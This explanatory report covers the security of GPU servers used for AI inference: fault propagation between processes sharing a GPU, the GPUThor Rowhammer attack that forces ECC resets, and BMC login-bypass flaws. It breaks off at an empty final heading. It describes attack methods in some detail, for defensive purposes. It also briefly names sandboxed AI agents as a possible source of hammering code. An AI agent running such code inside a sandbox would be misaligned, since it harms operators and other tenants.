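In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company running GPU servers for a financial customer asked whether it needed to update its driver to fix a use-after-free flaw from the May bulletin. The servers had no outside network connection, and the flaw had a "local" attack vector, meaning that an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. If only the operator's own software runs there, the update can probably wait for planned maintenance. A provider that rents out GPUs and runs tenants' containers on a shared driver should treat such a flaw as urgently as one that can be exploited over the network, because every tenant can already run code on the machine.

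## Faults that spread between processes sharing a GPU

A tenant may be able to stop another tenant's model without exploiting any driver flaw. If their processes share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), one invalid memory access in either process can end both. NVIDIA documents this behaviour, which is a side effect of how MPS gets more work out of each GPU.

Operators share GPUs because small models leave them mostly idle. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (Xing, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites GPU utilisation as low as 10% for inference. A model with a few billion parameters cannot fully use a GPU designed for much larger ones, and an operator who buys enough GPUs for the busiest hour has some sitting idle the rest of the day. A model that keeps a whole GPU busy gains little from sharing.

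### Time-slicing, MPS and MIG

When a program starts using a GPU, CUDA creates a context that holds the program's GPU memory, address space and queued work. The GPU does arithmetic in units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs).

In **time-slicing**, each process keeps its own context and the GPU switches between them. Only one process runs at a time, so if a small model needs a third of the SMs, the other two thirds are idle during its turn. Xing and colleagues report that each switch takes about 100 microseconds.

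Google Cloud's *Share GPUs across workloads with GPU time-sharing* says that time-slicing isolates errors between containers, while NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says that it provides no memory or fault isolation. Google and NVIDIA may mean different kinds of fault. Separate contexts should keep an invalid memory access in one process from affecting the others, but time-slicing doesn't limit how much GPU memory each process takes, so one process can use up the memory and make the others fail.

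**MPS** merges the work of several processes, called clients, into one shared context so they can run at the same time on different SMs. Each client still has its own address space, so it cannot read another's memory. The operator can cap each client's share of the SMs and GPU memory, but an error that destroys the shared context ends every client.

**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the hardware. NVIDIA (2025) describes up to seven instances, each with its own SMs, cache and path to memory, so a fault or heavy load in one shouldn't affect the others. But instances come in only a few fixed sizes. On a 40 GB A100, a model that needs 12 GB has to use a 20 GB instance. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the smallest instance on an H100 has 16 of the GPU's 132 SMs, so seven of these instances leave 20 SMs unused. The operator also has to wait until instances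 are idle to resize them.

| Method | What a fatal error in one process usually stops | Capacity that can go to waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-slicing | That process | SMs that the current process doesn't need |
| MPS | Every process in the shared context | Little, unless the operator sets strict limits |
| MIG | The processes in that instance | Memory and SMs that don't fit the fixed sizes, or that an idle instance holds |

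Containers with separate MIG instances still share the host's driver, so a flaw like the one Quarkslab found would probably affect them all.

### How an error spreads under MPS

The GPU's scheduler runs groups of command queues in turn. Each process normally has its own group, but MPS puts its clients' compute queues into a single group. Liu and colleagues found that after a fatal error, the GPU's management software shuts down the whole group in which the error occurred. Under MPS this stops every client, whereas with time-slicing it would stop only one process, which supports Google's account of error isolation.

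The error can also spread to other GPUs. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example with four clients on three GPUs. Client A uses GPU 0, client B uses GPUs 0 and 1, client C uses GPU 1, and client D uses GPU 2. If A causes a fatal error, B fails because it shares GPU 0 with A, C then fails because it shares GPU 1 with B, and only D keeps running.

If a language model were split across all eight GPUs in a machine under MPS, an error in a small model on any one of them could stop everything on all eight.

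The MPS server, which manages the shared context, then refuses new clients on the affected GPUs until every affected client has exited. NVIDIA relies on clients to exit when they receive the error, so a program that ignores it can keep the GPUs out of service for everyone. Once all the affected clients have exited, the server rebuilds its contexts and accepts clients again.

An error on the main processor can also affect other clients. NVIDIA warns that if a client crashes or someone kills it while its GPU work is unfinished, the other clients may hang, fail or produce corrupted results, and the operator has to restart the server and all its clients. NVIDIA provides a command that ends a client safely, but it doesn't help when a program crashes or Linux kills it because the machine has run out of memory.

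### The 19 fault scenarios

Liu and colleagues studied the open part of NVIDIA's driver and deliberately caused faults on four GPU models (RTX A6000, L40, A100 and H100). They identified 19 scenarios in which a process could cause a fatal error without disabling the GPU.

Fourteen of the faults involve the memory management unit (MMU), which converts the addresses a program uses into physical locations. The program may use an address that nothing has been assigned to, or write to memory it is only allowed to read. It may also access memory that the driver is already removing, or memory that the driver would have to move but isn't allowed to. Whether the fault spreads depends on whether the access came from an SM, the engine that copies data, or the unit that reads commands from the queues.

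The other five are execution errors in an SM, including an instruction the GPU doesn't recognise, a stack overflow, and a memory address that isn't aligned for the data stored there.

| Source of the fault | Scenarios | Ordinary CUDA programs can cause | Spread to other clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory access by an SM | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Memory access by the copy engine | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory access by the command reader | 4 | 1 | 1 |
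| Execution error in an SM | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary programs can cause 12 of the 19 faults, and ten of those terminate every client. The team caused two more through the driver's debugging interface, and these also spread. It found no way for a program to cause the remaining five. Faults in the copy engine don't spread because MPS gives each client its own group for copying.

Writing past the end of an array, one of the most common programming mistakes, can be enough for an attacker to cause a fault that spreads to other processes sharing the GPU.

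Memory faults and execution errors are handled by different software. When an address translation fails, the MMU records which command queue was responsible, so the driver can identify the client. The open-source nvidia-uvm module then checks whether it can resolve the fault. Only nvidia-uvm notifies the GPU's closed management software that a memory fault is fatal, so a modified module has time to intervene first.

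When an execution error occurs, the SM raises a general alarm that doesn't identify which queue caused it. The alarm goes directly to closed software that outside developers cannot change, much of which runs as firmware on the GPU System Processor. Liu and colleagues therefore designed one method to isolate memory faults and another to recover quickly from execution errors.

### Redirecting an invalid memory access

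Stopping nvidia-uvm from reporting the fault would not work, because the hardware would still be waiting for the invalid access to be resolved. Either the faulty client would occupy its SMs forever, or the whole group would stay suspended.

Liu and colleagues instead have the module connect the invalid address to a dummy page of memory that contains none of the other clients' data. The access succeeds when the hardware retries it, so the closed software receives no report of a fatal error and doesn't shut down the group.

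But the faulty process could then continue with meaningless data. To prevent this, the module blocks new work and sends the GPU a request to suspend the group, then repairs the address. The suspension takes effect only once the stuck access succeeds. The module then ends the faulty client with NVIDIA's safe command before letting the others resume.

The suspension proved necessary in testing. When the team only redirected the access, another stream of work in the same faulty process kept running. Adding the suspension stopped that stream.

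Most tests used one A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. In the first test, one client caused each of the nine memory faults the team could trigger while another client repeatedly ran a small computation. The second client failed in seven cases under standard MPS but kept running in all nine with isolation. In a more realistic test, the second client was a vLLM server running the language model Qwen2.5-14B on batches of 128 requests. The server crashed immediately without isolation, but with isolation its throughput stayed level with that of a run without any fault.

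The team also ran a model across two GPUs while a client on one of them caused a fault. Both workers survived, and all 471 requests returned correct results.

Ending the faulty client usually took between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and up to about one second when eight clients failed at once. The method suspends the whole group, so the healthy clients must pause for at least part of that time. A single pause may be too short to show in a throughput graph. A tenant who repeatedly reconnected and caused faults might still slow the others noticeably, but the tests did not cover this case.

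### Keeping a standby process ready

An execution error terminates every client process sharing the GPU, but the GPU still works. A normal restart wastes time initialising a new process and restoring data that was in GPU memory a moment earlier.

GPU memory normally belongs to the process that reserved it, and the driver frees it when that process dies. Newer CUDA functions let two processes share the same physical memory. Liu and colleagues use these to connect each active process to a standby that has already started but does no GPU work. The standby has its own context outside MPS, so it survives when the shared context fails. Because the standby still holds a reference to the memory, the driver keeps the weights and the KV cache in place. When its connection to the active process closes, the standby takes over.

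At first, all the clients' standbys run, including the faulty client's, and share the GPU by time-slicing. If the same client fails again, the others keep running, so the operator has time to find and remove it. The healthy clients then return to MPS.

On the A6000, the team caused an illegal-instruction error in the active vLLM server. The standby restored the earlier throughput after 355 milliseconds without output. A standby that used vLLM's own sleep mode, which keeps the process ready but must reload the weights from CPU memory, took 5.5 seconds. Standbys also took over after each of the other four kinds of execution error.

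On H100 GPUs, the team measured how long each application took to get back to the point it had reached before the error:

| Application | With a standby | Normal restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model on one GPU | 0.03 seconds | 19.5 seconds |
| Language model on two GPUs | 0.05 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Image generator | 0.63 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| ResNet50 image classifier | 0.14 seconds | 2.6 seconds |

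ResNet50 is so small that its weights load in a tenth of a second, so almost all the time saved comes from having a process already running. For the language model, having a process already running and keeping the weights in memory save about the same amount of time.

Each standby needs about 600 MB of GPU memory, far less than a second copy of a 14-billion-parameter model. Recording progress for the standby also reduced normal throughput by about 1% for the language model and the image generator. The isolation method does not reduce normal throughput, because its code runs only after a fault.

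### What the two remedies leave out

Neither remedy helps when a device fault, such as an uncorrectable memory error, forces a full reset. The reset erases everything the standby was going to reuse, so the operator still needs a replica on another GPU.

Clients of NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) compete for memory bandwidth and cache, so one tenant can slow another's service without causing any error.

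Both also require work from the operator. Isolation adds about 1,000 lines to a driver module that NVIDIA updates frequently, and the operator would have to port them to each new version. A mistake in those lines could crash the host's kernel. The standby needs separate code for each kind of application to record which data it can reuse and where to resume.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that memory faults made up 94% of the errors in a large study of H100 GPUs, which suggests that isolating these faults would by itself prevent most accidental outages. The figure is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker facing a driver that isolates memory faults could cause an execution error instead. The other clients would then depend on their standbys.

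### Static partitions in driver release r610

NVIDIA now offers some isolation of its own. In *MPS Error Isolation*, an older thread on its developer forum, an employee said that better isolation was difficult because the hardware does some of the error reporting, and would probably reduce performance.

Release r610 of the driver avoids the reporting problem by reserving SMs. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* explains that the operator can divide the SMs into static partitions and assign each client to one. If an SM reports an error, the driver can identify its partition and stop the faulty client there. Clients in the same partition don't have this protection from each other. NVIDIA calls the isolation "partial" and does not guarantee that it contains every GPU or system failure.

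The drawback is that clients can't borrow idle SMs from another partition. Liu and colleagues see this as another trade-off between utilisation and isolation, and argue that their method keeps the SMs shared. Their objection is strongest when demand is uneven. If two chatbots each have half the SMs and one is busy while the other is idle, half the GPU's computing power goes unused, as it would with two MIG instances.

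Static partitions are more flexible than MIG in other ways. On an H100, the operator can assign SMs in blocks of eight and does not have to divide the memory into fixed portions. Static partitions are probably the most practical option for an operator that runs its own models with steady traffic, since they need no changes to the driver's code.

### When shared failure is a vulnerability

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, a user reported that one faulty process had brought down the others under MPS, and NVIDIA staff replied that this was "expected behavior". Whether an operator should accept this behavior depends on whether all the processes are trusted.

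NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (2025) describes MPS as a system for "co-operative" applications, typically scientific programs that split one calculation among many processes. If one process fails, the calculation usually has to stop anyway, so it matters little that the others fail too.

An operator that runs several of its own models can also reasonably accept the risk. Suppose five small models share a GPU, and each causes a fatal error about once every 30 days. Under MPS, each model then goes down about every six days. If a restart takes 20 seconds, roughly what Liu and colleagues measured, each model is still available about 99.996% of the time. Many operators would accept that in return for using one GPU instead of five.

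This calculation no longer holds if an attacker controls one of the processes and can cause the error at will. The same behaviour is a serious vulnerability in a service that rents shares of a GPU to strangers. An operator who looks only for CVEs could easily miss it, because the software is working as NVIDIA intended.

By default, NVIDIA lets only one user's processes share an MPS server at a time, which gives some protection. But the rule compares operating system user IDs, and containers from different customers often all run as root, so it may not separate them. Google Cloud's *Share GPUs with multiple workloads using NVIDIA MPS* also warns that containers using MPS on its Kubernetes service need a setting that gives them access to some of the host's resources, which creates security risks beyond a shared outage.

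An operator may not be able to fully trust its own models either, because they process requests from outsiders. If a request can make one model access invalid GPU memory, whoever sends it can crash every model in the shared context. The vLLM bug that produced a token outside the model's vocabulary might have had this effect, since the worker could have tried to read a row of weights that didn't exist. An operator should therefore avoid running an experimental model under MPS alongside one that customers depend on, even if both belong to the same company.

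For tenants who don't trust each other, MIG is the safest of the three methods, and a separate GPU is safer still. Time-slicing confines many errors to the process that caused them, but Google advises using it only for workloads within the same trust boundary. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* also recommends running MPS or time-slicing inside MIG instances. If each tenant has its own instance and runs several small models in it under MPS, a fatal error in one model can stop that tenant's other models but should not affect other tenants' models.

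## Bit flips in GPU memory that force resets

On many GPUs, a memory error that the error-correcting code (ECC) cannot repair forces a full reset, and a standby process does not protect against this. Most of these errors come from wear or chance, but in 2026 researchers showed that a program running on certain NVIDIA GPUs can cause them deliberately through an effect called Rowhammer. The program needs no administrator rights. Because it doesn't exploit a software bug, a patch cannot remove the weakness.

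### How Rowhammer works

GPU memory is a type of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows. To read any part of a row, the memory chip has to activate the whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If a program activates the same row often enough in a short time, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so the checks that keep one process out of another's memory don't prevent this.

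Charge also leaks from undisturbed cells, so the chip regularly refreshes every row by restoring its charge. GDDR6, the memory on the cards that researchers have attacked, refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds, and an attacker has to flip the bit within that time. Newer memory tends to need less hammering. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed for a flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

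Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), a mechanism inside the chip that detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers activate many other rows as decoys to fill the tracker and make it miss the row used in the attack.

### What ECC can repair

ECC deals with flips that happen anyway. NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its workstation cards use, but tests suggest that they store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. Only some combinations of data and check byte are valid, and in a code of this kind any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits.

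A single flip leaves the block one bit away from the correct combination and at least three away from any other valid one, so ECC can repair it. Two flips can leave the block equally close to several valid combinations, in which case ECC detects an error but cannot determine the original. Three flips can leave the block one bit away from a wrong combination. ECC then flips a fourth bit, records a successful repair, and passes the wrong data to the program.

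### The attacks before GPUThor

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The University of Toronto team flipped only eight bits across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, but one flip in the right place was enough to ruin a model. In the 16-bit format that many models use for their weights, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.05 into about 3,277. Such flips cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

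In July 2025, NVIDIA urged its customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which can correct a single bit flip in a block of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). This was good advice at the time because flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same block.

Three attacks in 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. A flip in the right entry can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this to corrupt data that NVIDIA's driver trusts and take over the host. GDDRHammer and GeForge, developed by two other teams, reached the host's main memory directly, but they work only if the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, is off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026),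 the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings.

These takeovers also threatened availability, but ECC blocked all of the attacks on cards where it was turned on. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### Why GPUThor was stronger

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced far more flips, on four cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

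| Attack | Card | Flips per GB with ECC off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The GPUThor figures are extrapolated from four banks on each card. They come close to the 550,000 flips per GB that the Blacksmith attack achieved on DDR4 memory.

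Earlier GPU attacks activated every row in their pattern about equally often, so much of the short time between refreshes went to decoys. Attacks on ordinary computer memory had long used uneven patterns, which activate the row beside the target more often than the others. This hadn't worked on GPUs because the hardware merges repeated requests for the same data to save bandwidth, so most of the extra accesses never reached the memory chip. Lin and colleagues found out when the GPU merges requests and how to avoid it. They also found that TRR acts much less often than earlier teams had assumed, which left more time for hammering.

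The number of flips matters because ECC fails only when several land in the same block. If flips fall at random, the number of pairs in the same block grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. The results fit this quite well, since the A5000 had about five times as many flips per bank as the A4000 and about 24 times as many double-bit errors. The four cards together had 387 double-bit errors and two triple-bit errors. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double-bit errors and both triple-bit errors.

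### From two flipped bits to a reset

Those counts come from cards with ECC off, so they show only the errors ECC would have had to handle. The team also hammered an A6000 with ECC on to see how ECC handles them. It could not repeat this test on the other three models because it rented them from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable ECC, so everything known about GPUThor's effect on a card with ECC on comes from a single A6000.

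An outage begins when a program reads a memory block in which two bits have flipped. The GPU reports an uncorrectable error to the driver, and about 10 milliseconds later every process on the GPU ends, whichever customer it belongs to. The GPU accepts no more work until someone resets it. The inference server then has to restart and reload the model.

Hammering four memory banks for about a day each caused 94 uncorrectable errors. The tests also revealed one triple-bit error that ECC miscorrected.

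### How much downtime an attacker could cause

Ninety-four errors in four days of hammering is 23.5 a day, or one for every 1.02 hours that the card is running. Lin and colleagues assume that each repair takes 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. The share of time lost is then

**0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) = 22.7%**

which is about 5.5 hours a day. Multiplying 23.5 errors by 0.3 hours would give seven hours, but that would be wrong, because the attacker cannot hammer a card that is being repaired. The card would crash about 18 times a day.

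The error count is the only measurement in this estimate, and it comes from one card. The repair time comes from another team's study of different GPUs, the A100 and H100, and covers resetting a whole machine. A large model might need several more minutes to load before it can serve requests. The estimate also assumes that the attacker gets back onto the same card after every reset and that the operator does nothing to stop this.

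The result is sensitive to the error rate. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (August 2026) reports 11 uncorrectable errors from a day of hammering one bank. At that rate, the same formula gives 12% downtime. For the more vulnerable A5000, Lin and colleagues estimate one error every 20 minutes, which would take the card out of service 47% of the time.

A provider would presumably notice the problem long before the eighteenth crash, but identifying the attacker might be harder. NVIDIA's error log can include a process ID, but on a shared GPU the process that read the damaged block may well belong to the victim.

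### How the spare rows ran out

Each memory bank has eight spare rows. After an uncorrectable error, the card permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset, a process called row remapping. Remapping is a sensible response to a worn-out cell, and it keeps a card with a few bad rows in service for years.

According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a card sets a failure flag after a ninth error in the same memory bank, an error in a memory row it has already replaced, or 512 row replacements in total. If NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the flag, the owner can return the card as defective.

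The A6000 had its ninth error within 18 hours and then reported a hardware failure, although nothing had worn out. Lin and colleagues point out that dishonest owners could use this to get free replacements. The A5000 would probably qualify for replacement too, judging by its bit flips with ECC off.

For an inference service, the flag could turn a short outage into a long one. Operators check for it automatically. Facebook Research's *row_remap*, for example, describes a health check that looks for pending or failed remapping as a sign that a GPU needs a reset or replacement. An operator that withdraws every flagged card might lose a card for days instead of 18 minutes, and a replacement of the same model would very likely have the same weakness.

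Further attacks also become easier once the card runs out of spares, because the weak cells stay in use through every reset and reboot. An attacker who has found them once doesn't need to search again. The rate of one error an hour comes from searching whole banks, where most rows never produce an uncorrectable error. If an attacker could crash the card two minutes after each 18-minute repair, it would be out of service 90% of the time. The 22.7% figure is therefore not an upper limit, although Lin and colleagues did not measure this case.

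The team's estimate may be too high in another respect. In its main tests, the team bypassed row remapping to study the same weak rows repeatedly. An ordinary tenant could not bypass it, so until the spare rows ran out, remapping would remove some of the cells the attacker had just found.

### Trading silent errors for outages

Without ECC, the flips behind those 94 crashes would have silently corrupted data, as would thousands of single-bit flips that ECC repaired. ECC prevents most of this corruption and turns most of the rest into outages.

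For nearly any inference service, an outage from a reset triggered by ECC is better than running with a corrupted weight. A model with a corrupted weight may keep giving wrong answers until somebody notices and reloads it, which could take much longer than 18 minutes, and those wrong answers count as downtime too. An operator who counts only resets would miss this downtime and might wrongly conclude that ECC makes the service less reliable.

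Triple-bit errors still get past error correction. Lin and colleagues found only one on the protected A6000, but the card's counter recorded it as an ordinary corrected error, so an operator would have had no reason to investigate.

ECC doesn't fully prevent a takeover of the host either. A program can still use the damaged data during the 10 milliseconds before the processes end. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack, and with the IOMMU off the team gained full control of the host within that time. The attack using the one silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. ECC did make the attack much slower. Finding suitable cells without crashing the card took about four days, whereas with ECC off the whole takeover of an A6000 took 1.1 minutes.

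### Who could do this, and to which cards

An attacker has to run their own code on the GPU, because someone who only sends prompts doesn't control the model's memory accesses closely enough to hammer a chosen row. A tenant can run such code, and so can an intruder who has taken over an inference server through a flaw like ShadowMQ. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* also lists software packages from the internet and AI agents working in a sandbox as possible sources, which may run code even on a card that no other customer shares.

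The type of card matters just as much. Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor on several others and found no flips on any of them.

| Cards | Memory | Flips in the GPUThor tests | Error containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes | No |
| A10, RTX 3080 Mobile | GDDR6 | No | No |
| L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | No | No |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No | No |
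| A30 | HBM2 | No | Yes |

The A10, L4 and L40 are data-centre cards, so these results are reassuring for many operators of inference services. HBM is the stacked memory on NVIDIA's larger server GPUs, including the A100 and H100, which run many of the biggest models. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA found no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM2.

The cards on which GPUThor found no bit flips may be immune, or they may have a different version of TRR that a different pattern would defeat. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each of them, using patterns developed for the other four cards. Attacks can also improve quickly. A year before GPUThor, the best attack on an A6000 had produced only 16 flips per GB.

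The Next Web overstates the danger when it reports that GPUThor takes over the host on all four vulnerable cards with ECC on, because the team could test that only on the A6000. It also raises the possibility of a takeover on the A100, which uses a similar error-correcting code. An attacker would first have to flip bits in the A100's memory, and GPUThor offers no evidence that anyone can.

Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack only "partially effective". That seems fair for taking over a protected host, which needs days of preparation and some luck, but it understates the threat of denial of service. An attacker who only wants an outage can hammer one memory bank after another and wait, and on the A6000 this worked dozens of times.

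### Error containment on server GPUs

Uncorrectable errors do less damage on NVIDIA's larger server GPUs, starting with the A100, because these have error containment. NVIDIA (2022) explains that the GPU prevents the bad data from spreading and that the driver ends only the application that encountered it. Other programs keep running, and new ones can start. The driver also stops using the page of memory that contains the error, so the GPU does not need an immediate reset and the operator can wait until the next planned maintenance to replace the row.

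The H100 has the same feature, and NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists it for the newer Blackwell server GPUs. Ada-generation GPUs lack it, so an L40, like an A6000, needs a full reset after an uncorrectable error.

NVIDIA warns that containment fails for some rare errors, which can affect every program on the GPU and require a reset. The driver records a contained error as code 94 and an uncontained one as code 95, so an operator can tell from the log whether to reset the card at once.

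If someone did find a way to use Rowhammer on these GPUs, error containment would not necessarily protect the targeted tenant, because it only protects programs that never touch the damaged data. An attacker who flipped two bits in another tenant's weights would crash that tenant's model while everyone else's kept running. The victim could restart the model without waiting for a GPU reset, which would shorten the outage, but the attacker could then try again on a different row of memory.

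### What operators can do now

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and agreed to keep it secret until 25 August. NVIDIA published a security notice in August without assigning a CVE. According to OSG's (2026) summary for its members, the notice recommends turning on ECC, turning on the IOMMU and checking that it works, monitoring memory errors, and reviewing which users share GPUs. NVIDIA also recommends data-centre products where security matters more. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

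The researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November. There appears to be no public confirmation that they did, and no report of anyone using GPUThor outside a laboratory. Operators with vulnerable cards should still assume that others can reproduce the attack, because the paper describes the method in detail.

ECC is worth turning on because it protects against all the earlier attacks and accidental single-bit errors. Its check bytes take up 6.25% of GDDR6 memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, and some workloads run up to 10% slower. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 GB in 16-bit form, leaving roughly 20 GB on that card for the KV cache and everything else. ECC would reduce that space by 15%, so the server could handle fewer requests at once.

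AMD's *GPUHammer* gives similar advice for AMD's own GDDR6 cards, saying that ECC will either fix a flip or report it, but it leaves out the triple-bit case. Lin and colleagues tested only NVIDIA cards, so it is unclear whether this omission matters in practice for AMD's.

The IOMMU helps protect the host and the other GPUs in the machine. It does not prevent the reset, because the flips happen inside the GPU's own memory. It therefore does little for the availability of a single card, but on a machine with eight GPUs, a takeover of the host would put all eight at risk.

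**Monitoring** should work better against this attack than against most others in the lower layers. On the A6000, hammering one bank produced about 14,300 flips with ECC off and an average of 23.5 uncorrectable errors with ECC on. If the rates are comparable, ECC repairs around 600 single-bit flips for each error that crashes the card. An operator who sees a burst of repairs would therefore usually have time to suspend the responsible program before the first outage.

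However, the alarm has to respond early. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so an operator who checks it only once a day could easily miss how fast the errors arrived. Ordinary users can also read the counter, and the team used it to find weak cells. Hiding it from tenants might slow an attacker a little, but the team found another signal that revealed repairs.

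Companies that rent out whole GPUs have another reason to monitor remapped rows, because one customer could use up a card's spare rows and leave the next customer with a card close to reporting a failure. Recording the number of remapped rows before and after each rental would show who caused the damage.

Dedicated GPUs prevent one tenant from crashing another's model through a shared card, and the researchers recommend them for tenants who don't trust each other. Under time-slicing or NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), a reset stops everyone on the card. A tenant with a dedicated GPU can still hammer it, but the immediate outage affects only that tenant. The host remains at risk if other customers use its remaining GPUs, so a provider with vulnerable cards would be safest giving each untrusted tenant a whole machine. This is less wasteful with workstation cards than with an eight-GPU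 server, because many machines with workstation cards hold only one or two.

An operator that runs only its own models on A6000 cards has less to do. It would cover most of the risk by turning on ECC and the IOMMU, setting an alert for corrected errors, and keeping untrusted code off the GPU. Moving to a card on which GPUThor found no flips is more thorough, but few operators would replace working hardware for this reason alone.

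### Stronger protection in future memory

A complete solution requires new hardware. Stronger error-correcting codes such as Chipkill, which IBM developed for servers in the 1990s, can correct several flipped bits at once. They would prevent many of today's crashes, but they need more memory and bandwidth than the current code, which many GPU owners already turn off because of its overhead.

Some newer GPU memory, including HBM3 and GDDR7, has ECC inside the memory chips. Researchers have already defeated a similar feature in DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computers. Some NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel after repeated errors in one bank. Lin and colleagues expect this to slow the attack but not stop it, because the attacker has more spares to exhaust.

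Integrity checks, which detect any unauthorised change to data, would catch the triple-bit errors that ECC misses. They should prevent silent corruption and takeovers of the host. But a program that fails a check usually has to stop, so the attacker would still cause an outage.

For availability, the most useful defences are those that prevent the flips. Refresh Management gives the memory chip extra time to refresh threatened rows when a bank is unusually busy. Per-Row Activation Counting counts each row's activations separately, so an attacker can't overwhelm it with decoys as they can with TRR. Both are in standards for ordinary computer memory, and some GDDR6X chips use Refresh Management. Their effect on GPU speed is still largely unknown, which matters for inference because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory again for almost every token.

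## Attacks through a server's management controller

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board. Operators can usually use it to restart the server remotely, even after a driver freezes or the kernel panics. An attacker who takes over the BMC can stop every model on the machine, and may also prevent the operator from using the BMC to recover it.

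### A second computer inside the server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the server is off. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), one login provides access to the server's screen and keyboard, power switch, choice of startup disk and firmware updates. The BMC also reads the temperature, power and fan sensors. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

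Administrators reach a BMC over the network through IPMI, an old protocol, or Redfish, a newer one that works like a web service. Neither goes through the server's operating system, so even a fully patched kernel doesn't protect against attacks made through them.

### How attackers could bypass the login

Many server makers license and customise MegaRAC, BMC firmware written by the American company AMI. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an attacker gain administrator access without a password.

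A server's operating system can communicate with its BMC over an internal connection, and MegaRAC can accept requests from that connection without a login. The firmware identified these requests by an address written in the request itself, so anyone on the network could bypass the login by supplying the right address. AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium could not tell whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or a later change.

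Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms the flaw in an HPE Cray XD670, in emulated firmware from an Asus server, and in the code of an ASRock Rack device. The HPE machine is the most relevant here because customers use it for AI. Network World names about a dozen other companies that use MegaRAC, including NVIDIA and Supermicro, but a product that uses MegaRAC did not necessarily have the flaw. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025), its response to AMI's announcement, concerns a different flaw in the firmware that starts the main processor.

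Eclypsium's list of possible consequences is alarming, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Consequence | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A new administrator account | Eclypsium created one |
| Servers switched off | An ordinary function of such an account |
| Endless reboots that the owner cannot stop | Eclypsium lists this as possible |
| Damaged firmware or an unusable board | Eclypsium lists this as possible, and NVIDIA has shown part of it |
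| Physical damage from excess voltage | Eclypsium lists this as possible |

The power control in the second row is enough to cause an outage, since an intruder who can turn the server off doesn't need to damage anything. Endless reboots are also quite plausible, because they require only repeated use of the same function and some way to lock the owner out.

Experiments by NVIDIA's security team give some support to the idea that an attacker could damage a server's firmware. The team found 18 other flaws in AMI's BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. It first presented this work in August 2023 (DEF CON, *Breaking BMC*). With control of the BMC, the team could write directly to the chip that stores the host's startup firmware, and it did so to turn off Secure Boot, a check on the software that a server starts. Writing nonsense to the same chip would presumably stop the server from starting,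 though the team doesn't report trying it. Neither company describes a test of the voltage attack.

### What is known about real attacks

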